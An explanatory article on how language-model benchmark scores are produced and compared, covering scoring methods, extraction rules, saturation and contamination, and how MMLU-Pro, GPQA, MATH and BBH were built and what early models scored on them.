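# Difficulty, question counts and averaging in language-model benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, MATH, MuSR and IFEval

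## How a benchmark score is produced

A language-model benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each separately scored question or task is called an item, and the answer key lists the answers that count as correct. Researchers run a model on the collection and publish its score as a percentage, which readers use to compare it with other models. The score is usually accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tests alternatives borrowed from education, calls this "number right scoring" because a model earns one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise.

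Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because free-form answers are hard to score automatically. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, call this the "Key Problem" of evaluation in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Multiple choice avoids the problem because a program can check a letter, but it also lets a model earn points by guessing. The expected score from random guessing, called the chance level, is 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so a model that scores 30% on a four-option test has done little better than guessing.

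### One item, scored two ways

In one invented item, a train leaves at 9:50 and arrives at 13:15, and the model must choose the journey time from four options: (A) 2 h 25 min, (B) 3 h 25 min, (C) 3 h 35 min and (D) 4 h 25 min. The answer key lists B, and the three wrong options are called distractors.

The evaluator first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains the question, the lettered options and, at the end, the word "Answer:". Often the prompt is "few-shot", meaning that solved examples come before the question to show the form an answer should take. A test with five examples is called "5-shot", and a test with none is called "zero-shot".

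A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Likelihood scoring uses these probabilities to choose an answer without having the model write anything. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model assigns 0.21 to B, 0.17 to C, 0.08 to A, 0.04 to D and 0.30 to the word "The", with the remainder spread over other tokens. The scoring program compares only the probabilities of the four letters, takes B as the model's answer and awards the point if B is correct. If the model had written freely, it would most likely have started with "The".

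Some programs compare the full text of the options instead of the letters. The probability of a whole option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which programs compute as a sum of logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the text of the option and yᵢ is its i-th token. Each additional token can only lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. For example, an option of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has an overall probability of 0.25, while an option of four tokens with probability 0.6 each has an overall probability of 0.13, even though each of its tokens is more likely. Many evaluators therefore divide the sum by the option's length. The harness of Biderman and colleagues offers a version that divides by length in bytes.

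In the other method, the model writes an answer and a program extracts a letter from it. Evaluators often ask for a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. For the train item, a model might write that 9:50 to 12:50 is three hours, that 12:50 to 13:15 is 25 minutes, and that the answer is (B). Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, used a three-stage extraction rule. Their program searches for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and picks an option at random if both searches fail. A model that solved the train item but ended with "so the journey takes 3 h 25 min" would therefore have only a one-in-four chance of getting the point.

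If a question has no answer options, the program can use exact match, which accepts the extracted answer only if it is the same string as the key. A strict version marks "205 minutes" wrong if the key is "3 h 25 min", unless someone has written a rule that converts one into the other.

Biderman and colleagues recommend likelihood scoring for small or weak models and for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model may give the right option the highest probability but fail to write a clear answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) uses the probabilities of the options to score base models on multiple-choice tasks. Written answers are closer to how people use chatbots, and they leave room for reasoning. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a chain of thought raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19% on their own harder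 questions, whereas most models did better answering directly on the older benchmark MMLU. Many companies do not let outsiders see their models' probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by likelihood and closed models by their written answers. Its results therefore place two different measurements side by side.

### How much the method changes the score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge, with four options per question. In 2023 readers noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, traced the difference to the scoring code in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* It put the same models through three programs, each supposed to compute an MMLU score.

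| Model (2023) | Probabilities of the four letters | Letter the model generates | Probabilities of the full options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by more than six points under two of the programs and trails it under the third. GPT-NeoX-20B scores near chance except under the program that compares full options. The prompts also differed slightly, so the table does not isolate the effect of the scoring method, but it does show that "MMLU score" could mean different quantities when no further detail was given.

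Newer measurements support this. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU items in four ways. Written answers gave 77.2% zero-shot and 75.2% 5-shot, and likelihood scoring with a plain 5-shot prompt gave 75.8%. Likelihood scoring with a chat template, which formats the prompt as a conversation, gave only 21.1%, below chance. The program read the probabilities at the first position of the reply, where the answer letter did not reliably belong with that formatting. The gap between this set-up and written answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction would work across models.

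Scores on written answers can depend on the extraction rule and the limit on reply length. Verma also scored one stored set of replies to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, changing only the extraction rule. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, because it often picked up an intermediate result. In a separate run on the same problems, the model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply and 0.08% with a limit of eight, which cut it off before it could answer.

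These are extreme cases, from one author and a few fairly small models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, give a better idea of the usual size of the effect. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Likelihood scoring and written answers disagreed by as much as 40.9 points, but the median difference among the eight models affected was 2.8. The very large gaps are faults that an evaluator will usually find by reading a handful of outputs. A gap of two or three points is more troublesome, because neighbouring models are often no further apart than that and a reader who sees only the percentages cannot detect it.

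### Saturation, contamination and harder questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. The best model tested, UnifiedQA, had extra training on other question-answering datasets and scored 48.9%. The largest version of GPT-3, a much bigger model without that training, scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions scored near chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but they had to guess part of this figure where exam statistics were missing. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and progress then stalled. Wang and colleagues reported that by mid-2024 most leading models scored between 86% and 87%, and the new GPT-4o scored 87.4%.

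Several models have since passed that plateau and scored above 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The paper adds that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or positioning. Wang and colleagues attributed the plateau partly to errors in the answer key, which set a ceiling below 100% that the best models had reached. The key did contain errors, but a ceiling of 87% is hard to reconcile with later scores above 90%, unless the later models had learned some of the key's mistakes in training.

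A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest reachable score that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, the typical size of its random error. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which means that the top five models were within about 0.6 standard errors of each other. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The count of 29 depends heavily on the assumption that a test of n items should be treated as if it had only √n, so that 10,000 items count as 100. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item in full, the benchmarks kept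 roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall. Developers may collect web pages that contain the benchmark's files or discussions of its questions, fine-tune a model on similar exercises, or occasionally add test items on purpose. MMLU was exposed from the start because students had gathered its questions from free websites. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of these questions and found matching text and the correct answer for 13.8%, though a question's presence online does not prove that a given model trained on it. New benchmarks are soon exposed too, because copies spread through repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark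 Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes.

The effect of contamination on a comparison between models depends on whether they share it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original test items and on paraphrases of them. Models deliberately trained on test items gained about 19 points on the originals. Among 47 public models, however, the rankings on originals and paraphrases were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study's four benchmarks include MMLU but none of the harder sets that followed it.

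People write new benchmark items because they are less likely to be in existing training data, and harder ones because they separate the best models' scores again. GPT-4o led its predecessor GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro, the replacement that Wang and colleagues built. But difficult items are hard to produce in quantity. Biderman and colleagues observe that benchmarks shrink as they move to advanced material, and the random error in their scores grows. A harder benchmark can therefore widen the gaps between models while making each gap less certain.

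### Six benchmarks and one average

No single set covers everything that people want from a model, so evaluators often use a composite suite: several benchmarks run together and reported as one combined score. One of the most widely used was the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced it in June 2024 and gave saturation, contamination and errors in the old benchmarks as the reasons for replacing them. The new suite had six parts, which Hugging Face describes as follows:

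- MMLU-Pro: a revision of MMLU with up to ten options per question and more need for reasoning.
- GPQA: questions in biology, physics and chemistry that domain experts wrote to be very hard for anyone outside the field.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH): 23 tasks in logic, arithmetic and language on which earlier models had not beaten people.
- MATH: high-school competition problems, of which the leaderboard kept only the hardest level.
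- MuSR: murder mysteries and other puzzles set in stories of about 1,000 words.
- IFEval: instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword.

The leaderboard rescaled these scores so that random guessing counted as zero, then averaged them. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models across the leaderboard's versions before archiving it.

A small gap between two scores in such a table may not mean anything. On a test of 200 items, a lead of one point is two items, which luck or a different extraction rule could easily produce. An average of several scores can also be misleading, because models with very different strengths can have the same average. For example, one model might score 70 in mathematics and 30 in following instructions, while another scores 30 and 70.

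Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Papers and documentation from benchmark builders show where the items came from and which ones the builders discarded. Statistical theory and simulation give the random error to expect from a certain number of items, under assumptions about how items and models vary. Item-level response data record which model answered which item correctly, so researchers can measure difficulty instead of relying on the builders' claims about it. Controlled experiments change one feature, such as the number of options, and hold the rest constant, which makes them the best evidence about causes. In audits, people recheck answer keys and scoring programs and look for test items in training data. Leaderboards cover far more models than any experiment, but users chose which models to submit, and many of those were variants of one another.

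## MMLU-Pro and GPQA: how expert multiple-choice questions were made hard

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are both academic multiple-choice benchmarks, but they were made hard in different ways. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro from MMLU by removing questions that small language models could already answer and adding new questions and more answer options. For GPQA, released in November 2023, David Rein and colleagues had scientists write new questions, then tested whether people from other fields could answer them using the web.

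Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the benchmark builders' own records, which are much better evidence of how the questions were chosen than of how later models answer them. A model may still answer from memory or by ruling out implausible options, even when a question was written to require several steps of reasoning.

### Removing what small models could answer

Wang and colleagues first merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14. They then ran eight small models on 13,937 of its questions: four versions of Meta's Llama 2, two of 01.AI's Yi-6B, Mistral-7B, and Google's Gemma-7B. Each had between 6 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If more than four of the eight models answered a question correctly, the team removed it as too easy. This eliminated 5,886 questions, or 42%. Business lost 60% of its questions and history 57%, while mathematics lost only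 16%, so small models of that generation evidently did better on facts than on calculations.

The rule is noisy: of two equally difficult questions, one may be removed and the other kept by chance. If the eight models answer independently and each has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the rule removes that question 94% of the time. It removes the question 36% of the time if each model has a 50% chance, and 3% of the time if all eight are guessing among four options. The models were not really independent, because half of them were versions of Llama 2. A question that all four of these answered correctly needed only one more correct answer to be removed.

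A question counted as hard if these particular models tended to get it wrong. They may have lacked a fact that was rare in their training data but common in another model's, or they may have been unable to do the calculation. The answer key may also have been wrong, in which case a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong and the question looked difficult. Filtering of this kind therefore raises the share of faulty questions. If every faulty question in MMLU survived the filter, that share would have risen by a factor of 1.7.

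The filter also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering, almost by definition. Gemma-7B scored 66.0% on MMLU when it answered directly. If it got 80% to 90% of the removed questions right, it would score between 48% and 56% on the rest, even without harder questions or more answer options.

Later models are likely to improve quickly on questions chosen this way. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, explains why in The Transcript Desk's interview transcript *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Picking tasks because current models fail them selects for unusual weak spots, and the next models improve sharply there, partly through "regression to the mean". Barnes was talking about ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The effect is probably milder in MMLU-Pro, because its eight filter models were already well behind the best models of 2024.

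### New questions, more options and expert review

The finished set also contains 5,222 questions from three other sources: 4,083 from a website of worked study problems, 598 from TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem, and 541 from SciBench, a collection of college-level science problems. The website's problems came with full solutions and TheoremQA's with brief answers, so Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to turn both into four-option questions. The model extracted a short answer and wrote three wrong options, and people then compared its answers with the originals. Wang and colleagues describe the eight-model filter only for the MMLU questions, so the other 43% of MMLU-Pro apparently never went through it.

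GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question, bringing the number of options to ten. The example in its instructions asks about the structure of the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members with a veto and ten rotating members without one. The new options include "20 members, half of whom have veto power" and several versions with ten permanent members. Someone who knows only that there are five permanent members can rule out seven of the ten options. So having ten options makes blind guessing much less likely to succeed, but does less to stop a model with partial knowledge. Wang and colleagues later tested GPT-4-Turbo along with other models, and they report that writing the distractors gave it no advantage.

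Human experts reviewed the results in two phases. In the first, they checked the answer keys and removed questions that did not suit multiple choice, such as proofs, or that depended on a missing image. In the second, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro flagged distractors that might be correct, which Wang and colleagues call "false negatives", and the experts checked them. Across all four sources, the review found 844 wrong answers, 2,266 false negatives and 1,263 bad questions.

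Most of the false negatives (1,953) were in questions from MMLU, which already had four options. This suggests that many of the errors arose when GPT-4-Turbo added six more. The study website was the least reliable source, with 862 of the bad questions and 483 of the wrong answers. The wrong answers were partly due to GPT-4-Turbo extracting answers badly.

These counts do not account for all the MMLU questions lost after the filter. The filter left 8,051, of which 6,810 are in the finished set. Philosophy alone fell from 1,248 questions to 499, a loss of 749, but the reviewers recorded only 735 wrong answers and bad questions across all MMLU subjects. The reviewers may also have deleted questions that had false negatives, or the team may have taken a further step that it did not describe.

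Because the experts deleted false negatives, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47. The chance level is therefore slightly above 10%. To produce that average, the shorter questions must have about 6.9 options each. If they all had close to that number, the chance level would be

0.83 × 1/10 + 0.17 × 1/6.9 ≈ 10.8%.

A wider spread in the number of options would raise the chance level, because questions with very few options are much easier to guess. But even if the shorter questions all had either two or nine options, the chance level would be only about 12%.

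### What MMLU-Pro contains, and its first results

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. The table shows how the filter and the additions changed each subject.

| Subject | MMLU questions at the start | Removed as too easy | Questions in MMLU-Pro | Share of these from MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,063 | 16% | 1,351 | 63% |
| Physics | 629 | 27% | 1,299 | 32% |
| Chemistry | 303 | 27% | 1,132 | 16% |
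| Law | 1,763 | 35% | 1,101 | 100% |
| Engineering | 145 | 38% | 969 | 7% |
| Other | 2,340 | 56% | 924 | 100% |
| Economics | 742 | 37% | 844 | 53% |
| Health | 1,562 | 44% | 818 | 100% |
| Psychology | 1,145 | 54% | 798 | 62% |
| Business | 437 | 60% | 789 | 20% |
| Biology | 454 | 50% | 717 | 31% |
| Philosophy | 2,012 | 38% | 499 | 100% |
| Computer science | 412 | 31% | 410 | 67% |
| History | 930 | 57% | 381 | 100% |
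| Total | 13,937 | 42% | 12,032 | 57% |

Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering together rose from 15% of the initial questions to 39% of MMLU-Pro, while law, philosophy and history fell from 34% to 16%. This shift affects how models with different strengths compare. At launch, InternMath-20B-Plus, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 37.1% overall and Llama-2-70B scored 37.5%. InternMath-20B-Plus scored 56.1% in mathematics and 20.5% in history, while Llama-2-70B scored 26.8% and 45.9%. With MMLU's old mix of subjects, Llama-2-70B would have been clearly ahead.

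Wang and colleagues tested more than 50 models in the spring of 2024, most of them with five solved examples and a chain of thought. GPT-4o came first with 72.6%, followed by Gemini-1.5-Pro with 69.0% and Claude 3 Opus with 68.5%. The best open model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 56.2%, and Gemma-2B scored 15.9%, not far above chance. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

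Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance level. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU with a chain of thought, which gives k = 0.85. Lowering c from 25% to 10.8% would lower its score by about two points, but the score fell by 16. For Gemma-7B, the same calculation accounts for seven of the 29 points lost. The remainder must come from harder questions, the new mix of subjects and more tempting distractors. Wang and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the contribution of each cannot be determined from the launch results.

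Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU. GPT-4-Turbo gained 15 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama-3-8B gained four. Wang and colleagues concluded that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning, which is plausible because it has many more calculations. However, an overall gain does not show that the law or history questions, all of which came from MMLU, need more reasoning than before.

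Experts also examined 120 randomly chosen questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They attributed 39% of the errors to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation mistakes. In 5% of cases the model did not choose an option, and in 2% the answer key was wrong. The remaining errors included cases where the model misread the question or its answer could not be extracted.

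The boundary between the two largest categories is blurred. One question gave the focal length of a lens in air as 10 inches and asked for its focal length in water. GPT-4o used the difference between the two refractive indices where it needed their ratio, and got 26.5 inches. No option matched, so it chose the nearest, 25.2. The experts classified this as missing knowledge, but it could as easily count as faulty reasoning. The 2% for wrong keys leaves out any wrong key that GPT-4o happened to match, because the experts looked only at questions it had missed.

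### GPQA: questions that a search does not solve

In the interview with The Transcript Desk, Rein names scalable oversight as a major motive for GPQA. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can check an AI system's work on tasks that require expertise they lack. To study it, researchers need questions that experts can answer reliably and other people cannot, even when they try hard.

An expert who holds or is studying for a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry writes each GPQA question, with four options. A second expert in that field answers it and comments, and the writer revises it. A third expert then answers the revised version. Finally, several skilled people from outside the field try to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

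These outsiders spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). This is why the questions are called "Google-proof". A question can be Google-proof even if the relevant facts are on the web, because a capable person from another field can look up every term and still be unable to put the answer together. The chance level is 25%, so if we again assume that people either know the answer or guess, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers. Experts in the right field scored 65%, which means they knew 53%.

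Rein and colleagues also give a higher figure for experts, 74%, which leaves out clear mistakes that the experts themselves recognised afterwards, such as slips in working. Other writers often misreport this figure. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, for example, describes it as leaving out flawed questions. Ivanov and Penchev (2024), in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, call it "estimated objectivity", which is closer because an expert who admits a slip is accepting the answer key. On the remaining 26%, either the question was faulty or the expert did not know enough to judge it.

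GPQA comes in an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and a Diamond set of 198. Diamond contains the questions that both checking experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders answered wrongly. Taken literally, this rule would give the experts a score of 100% on Diamond, but LabIndex, an unsigned online index of benchmarks, reports 81.3%. The rule and the score can both be right only if Rein and colleagues also included some questions where an expert first answered wrongly and then accepted the correct answer. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* supports this reading by describing Diamond as the questions on which experts "agreed on the solution".

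Early results do not show that Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA for models, although many descriptions say it is. The scores below are from Anthropic's model card, which takes the GPT figures from Rein and colleagues. All the models used a chain of thought, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Diamond (198) | Main (448) | Extended (546) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
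| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.4% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.3% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4 | 35.7% | 39.5% | 38.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.1% | 28.9% | 28.4% |

Opus and Sonnet did slightly better on Diamond than on the larger sets, and the other three did slightly worse. GPT-4 scored four points lower on Diamond than on the main set, a difference of about eight Diamond questions. The two halves of the selection rule probably have opposite effects on difficulty. Requiring outsiders to fail makes the questions more specialised, while requiring experts to succeed removes ambiguous and faulty questions that can't be solved through knowledge.

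Anthropic found that GPQA scores varied a lot between runs, so it averaged ten runs on Diamond and shuffled the answer options each time. It also showed Opus five solved examples, had it answer each question 32 times, and took the most frequent answer, which raised the score to 59.5%. Live Science cited Rein as reporting that Claude 3 scored about 60%, which matches the result of this second method. GPT-4's 35.7% came from one attempt at each question, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

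Comparisons with people are also easy to get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as results on Diamond, but those figures describe the wider collection. Diamond's own human scores are biased because its questions were selected using the same people's answers. An expert's lucky guess helped a question qualify and also counted towards the experts' accuracy.

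Testing new experts avoids this circularity. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* says that OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, to compare them with its o1 model. Their score is probably the 69.7% that Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the test, attributes to "the paper". The same page gives 65% for the original experts. If 69.7% is the recruits' score, it is about 12 points below the 81.3% scored by the experts whose answers were used to select the questions. Some drop is expected, though the two groups may also have differed in ability or effort.

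### Two meanings of difficulty

A question from MMLU counted as hard enough for MMLU-Pro if at least four of eight small models failed it. This standard depends on the models available in early 2024, so a team that repeated the exercise with different models would end up with a different set. The questions in GPQA Diamond are hard in the sense that most of a small group of educated outsiders failed each one after a long search. Because that standard doesn't depend on any model, selection did not lower GPT-4's first scores on GPQA the way it lowered Gemma-7B's score on MMLU-Pro.

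Difficulty for human non-experts is a poor predictor of difficulty for models. Non-experts struggle with GPQA largely because each has studied only one field, whereas a language model may have been trained on textbooks and papers in all three. In 2023 GPT-4 scored only a few points above the human non-experts, but the best models now score above 95% on Diamond, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the test as archived because of saturation.

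The two methods also differ in how well they catch wrong answer keys. A wrong key helps a question pass MMLU-Pro's first filter because it makes the models appear to fail, so the builders must rely on later review to catch it. Diamond's rule usually excludes a question with a wrong key, because two experts would both have to choose the wrong option marked as correct. If both were guessing, this would happen one time in 16. It is more likely if they share a misconception with the question's writer, so the rule reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

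Much of the difference in size between MMLU-Pro and GPQA comes from how much human work each question required. Wang and colleagues screened 13,937 questions by running eight small models, and they estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters gets through MMLU-Pro in under half an hour. For GPQA, at 30 minutes per question, one outsider would need more than 270 hours of skilled work to attempt all 546 questions, and each question needed several outsiders as well as a writer and two experts.

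## MATH, BBH, MuSR and IFEval: problems whose answers a program can check

MMLU-Pro and GPQA relied on experts to confirm their answers. The other four benchmarks on the leaderboard needed much less expert checking. MATH takes its answers from published competition solutions, and many answers in BBH follow from a short calculation. In MuSR, each answer was fixed before a language model wrote the story around it. IFEval uses small programs instead of an answer key to test whether a reply meets a stated condition, such as a word limit. In all four, though, the program checks only part of what a good answer involves.

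### MATH: competition problems with a final answer

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. They set aside 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem has a written solution. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so a model that reads only text can still attempt the geometry problems.

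Most of these problems can't be solved with a standard school method. In one of the easier ones, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. The four colours give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs of different colours, and a pair of yellows brings the total to seven. The arithmetic is easy once the solver sees that mixed pairs and matching pairs must be counted separately.

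Every MATH problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that they set the levels "following AoPS", meaning Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The levels therefore reflect human judgment rather than a measured success rate, and it is unclear whether the website rated each problem or only supplied the scale. Level 5 marks the hardest problems in each subject, so a Level 5 problem in prealgebra and one in precalculus can differ a lot in difficulty. The levels did predict how well early models would do. The largest version of GPT-2 scored about 15% on Level 1 and 4% on Level 5.

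The Open LLM Leaderboard kept only the 1,324 Level 5 problems from the MATH test set, about a quarter of its 5,000 problems. A sample problem in Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) defines an operation # by three rules. The rules are that a # 0 = a, a # b = b # a, and (a + 1) # b = (a # b) + b + 1 for any numbers a and b. The task is to find 11 # 5. The first two rules give 0 # 5 = 5. By the third, each increase of one in the first number adds 5 + 1 = 6, so 11 # 5 = 5 + 11 × 6 = 71.

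MATH-500 consists of 500 problems drawn uniformly at random from the 5,000 in the MATH test set. It covers all five levels, so a score on it is not comparable with a score on the Level 5 subset. The selection comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which OpenAI researchers moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training set because they wanted more training problems. Other evaluators have since used the remaining 500 as a benchmark. Because the draw was random, the enlarged training set contains about nine in ten of the leaderboard's Level 5 problems, or roughly 1,190, so training on that set includes most of the problems in the leaderboard's test.

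The model must put its final answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box, and a program compares that answer with the key. The program ignores spaces and units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts factors in any order, but otherwise requires an exact match. The leaderboard used a different checker, which marked many correct answers wrong until Hugging Face replaced it in 2025.

Neither checker evaluates the working, so a correct answer reached through invalid steps still counts as correct. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-2 was asked for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a and b are positive, a is larger than b, and ab = 8. It wrote a string of invalid inequalities and ended with 8, which is the correct answer.

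The human baseline comes from six university students, who each spent an hour on the same 20 test problems without a calculator. Four of them had helped write the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 problems, an average of 72%. The student with the lowest score, 40%, does not like mathematics. One of the two students who scored 90% had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and missed two problems, both because of arithmetic errors. With only 20 problems, the 40% score has a standard error of 11 percentage points. These results give a rough idea of how hard the problems are for people who study computer science, but they don't establish a human level for MATH.

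In 2021 the best model on MATH was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which scored 6.9% after extra training on mathematics exercises. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% when the prompt contained eight solved examples. GPT-2's score fell to 5.3% when it wrote out a solution before its answer, probably because early mistakes led to later ones. Extrapolating from these results, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms.

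The extrapolation assumed that only model size would change, but much else changed too, including training methods, some of which now reward correct reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) quotes scores on the 2024 AIME, a contest of the kind that supplied many Level 5 problems. GPT-4o scored 13.4%, OpenAI's o1 83.3% and its o3-mini 87.3%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that language models have since performed at gold-medal standard on the IMO. MATH is now too easy to be a useful test of the best models.

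### BBH: tasks on which models trailed the average rater

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked 23 of them as BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they first dropped any task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and any task that did not use multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

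The human scores came from BIG-Bench. Because the selection rule used the raters' average, it could exclude a task even if the best raters still scored far above every model. "Hard" in BBH therefore means that models scored below the raters' average in 2022.

BBH has 6,511 questions, with up to 250 in each task. This total fits a count of 27 tasks rather than 23, which could hold at most 5,750 questions. The counts differ because two of the tasks, on logical deduction and on tracking shuffled objects, come in three versions each, with three, five or seven objects, and some copies of BBH list the versions separately. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) uses one of those copies.

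According to *Watch Your Steps* (2024), about half the tasks are algorithmic, meaning that a short program could solve them once it had extracted the relevant facts, and the rest depend on understanding language. One algorithmic item, reproduced in *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), is to calculate ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). The first bracket is −163 and the second is 65, so the answer is −228. In one language task, the model picks which of two statements is sarcastic, and in another it picks the film someone would probably enjoy, given a few they liked.

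Evaluators usually show the model three solved examples before each BBH question. Hugging Face's leaderboard ran 24 of BBH's 27 subtasks and scored them all as multiple choice. Its list omits word sorting, closing sequences of brackets and multistep arithmetic, which all normally require a written answer, although Hugging Face describes BBH as including multistep arithmetic. If the 24 subtasks count equally, random guessing scores about 29%, because eight of them have only two options.

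Chain-of-thought prompting quickly improved these results. When models had to answer directly, neither GPT-3 nor Google's PaLM beat the average rater on any of the 23 tasks. With a chain of thought, PaLM beat the raters on 10 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). PaLM's result is better evidence that the prompt helped, because the same model had failed with direct answers. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* does not list Codex among the models that failed, so its result may be partly due to a better model. Even so, many of the tasks were evidently hard because models had to answer without working through the problem first.

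Letting a model use code raises BBH scores further. Li and colleagues had a model write a program for each question. A Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the model supplied the results of the others, such as a check for whether a sentence is sarcastic. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, this method scored 84% on BBH, compared with 72% for an ordinary chain of thought. With GPT-4, it scored 91%. Scores on tasks such as multistep arithmetic rose to nearly 100%, because such tasks are much easier to do in code than in words.

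### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

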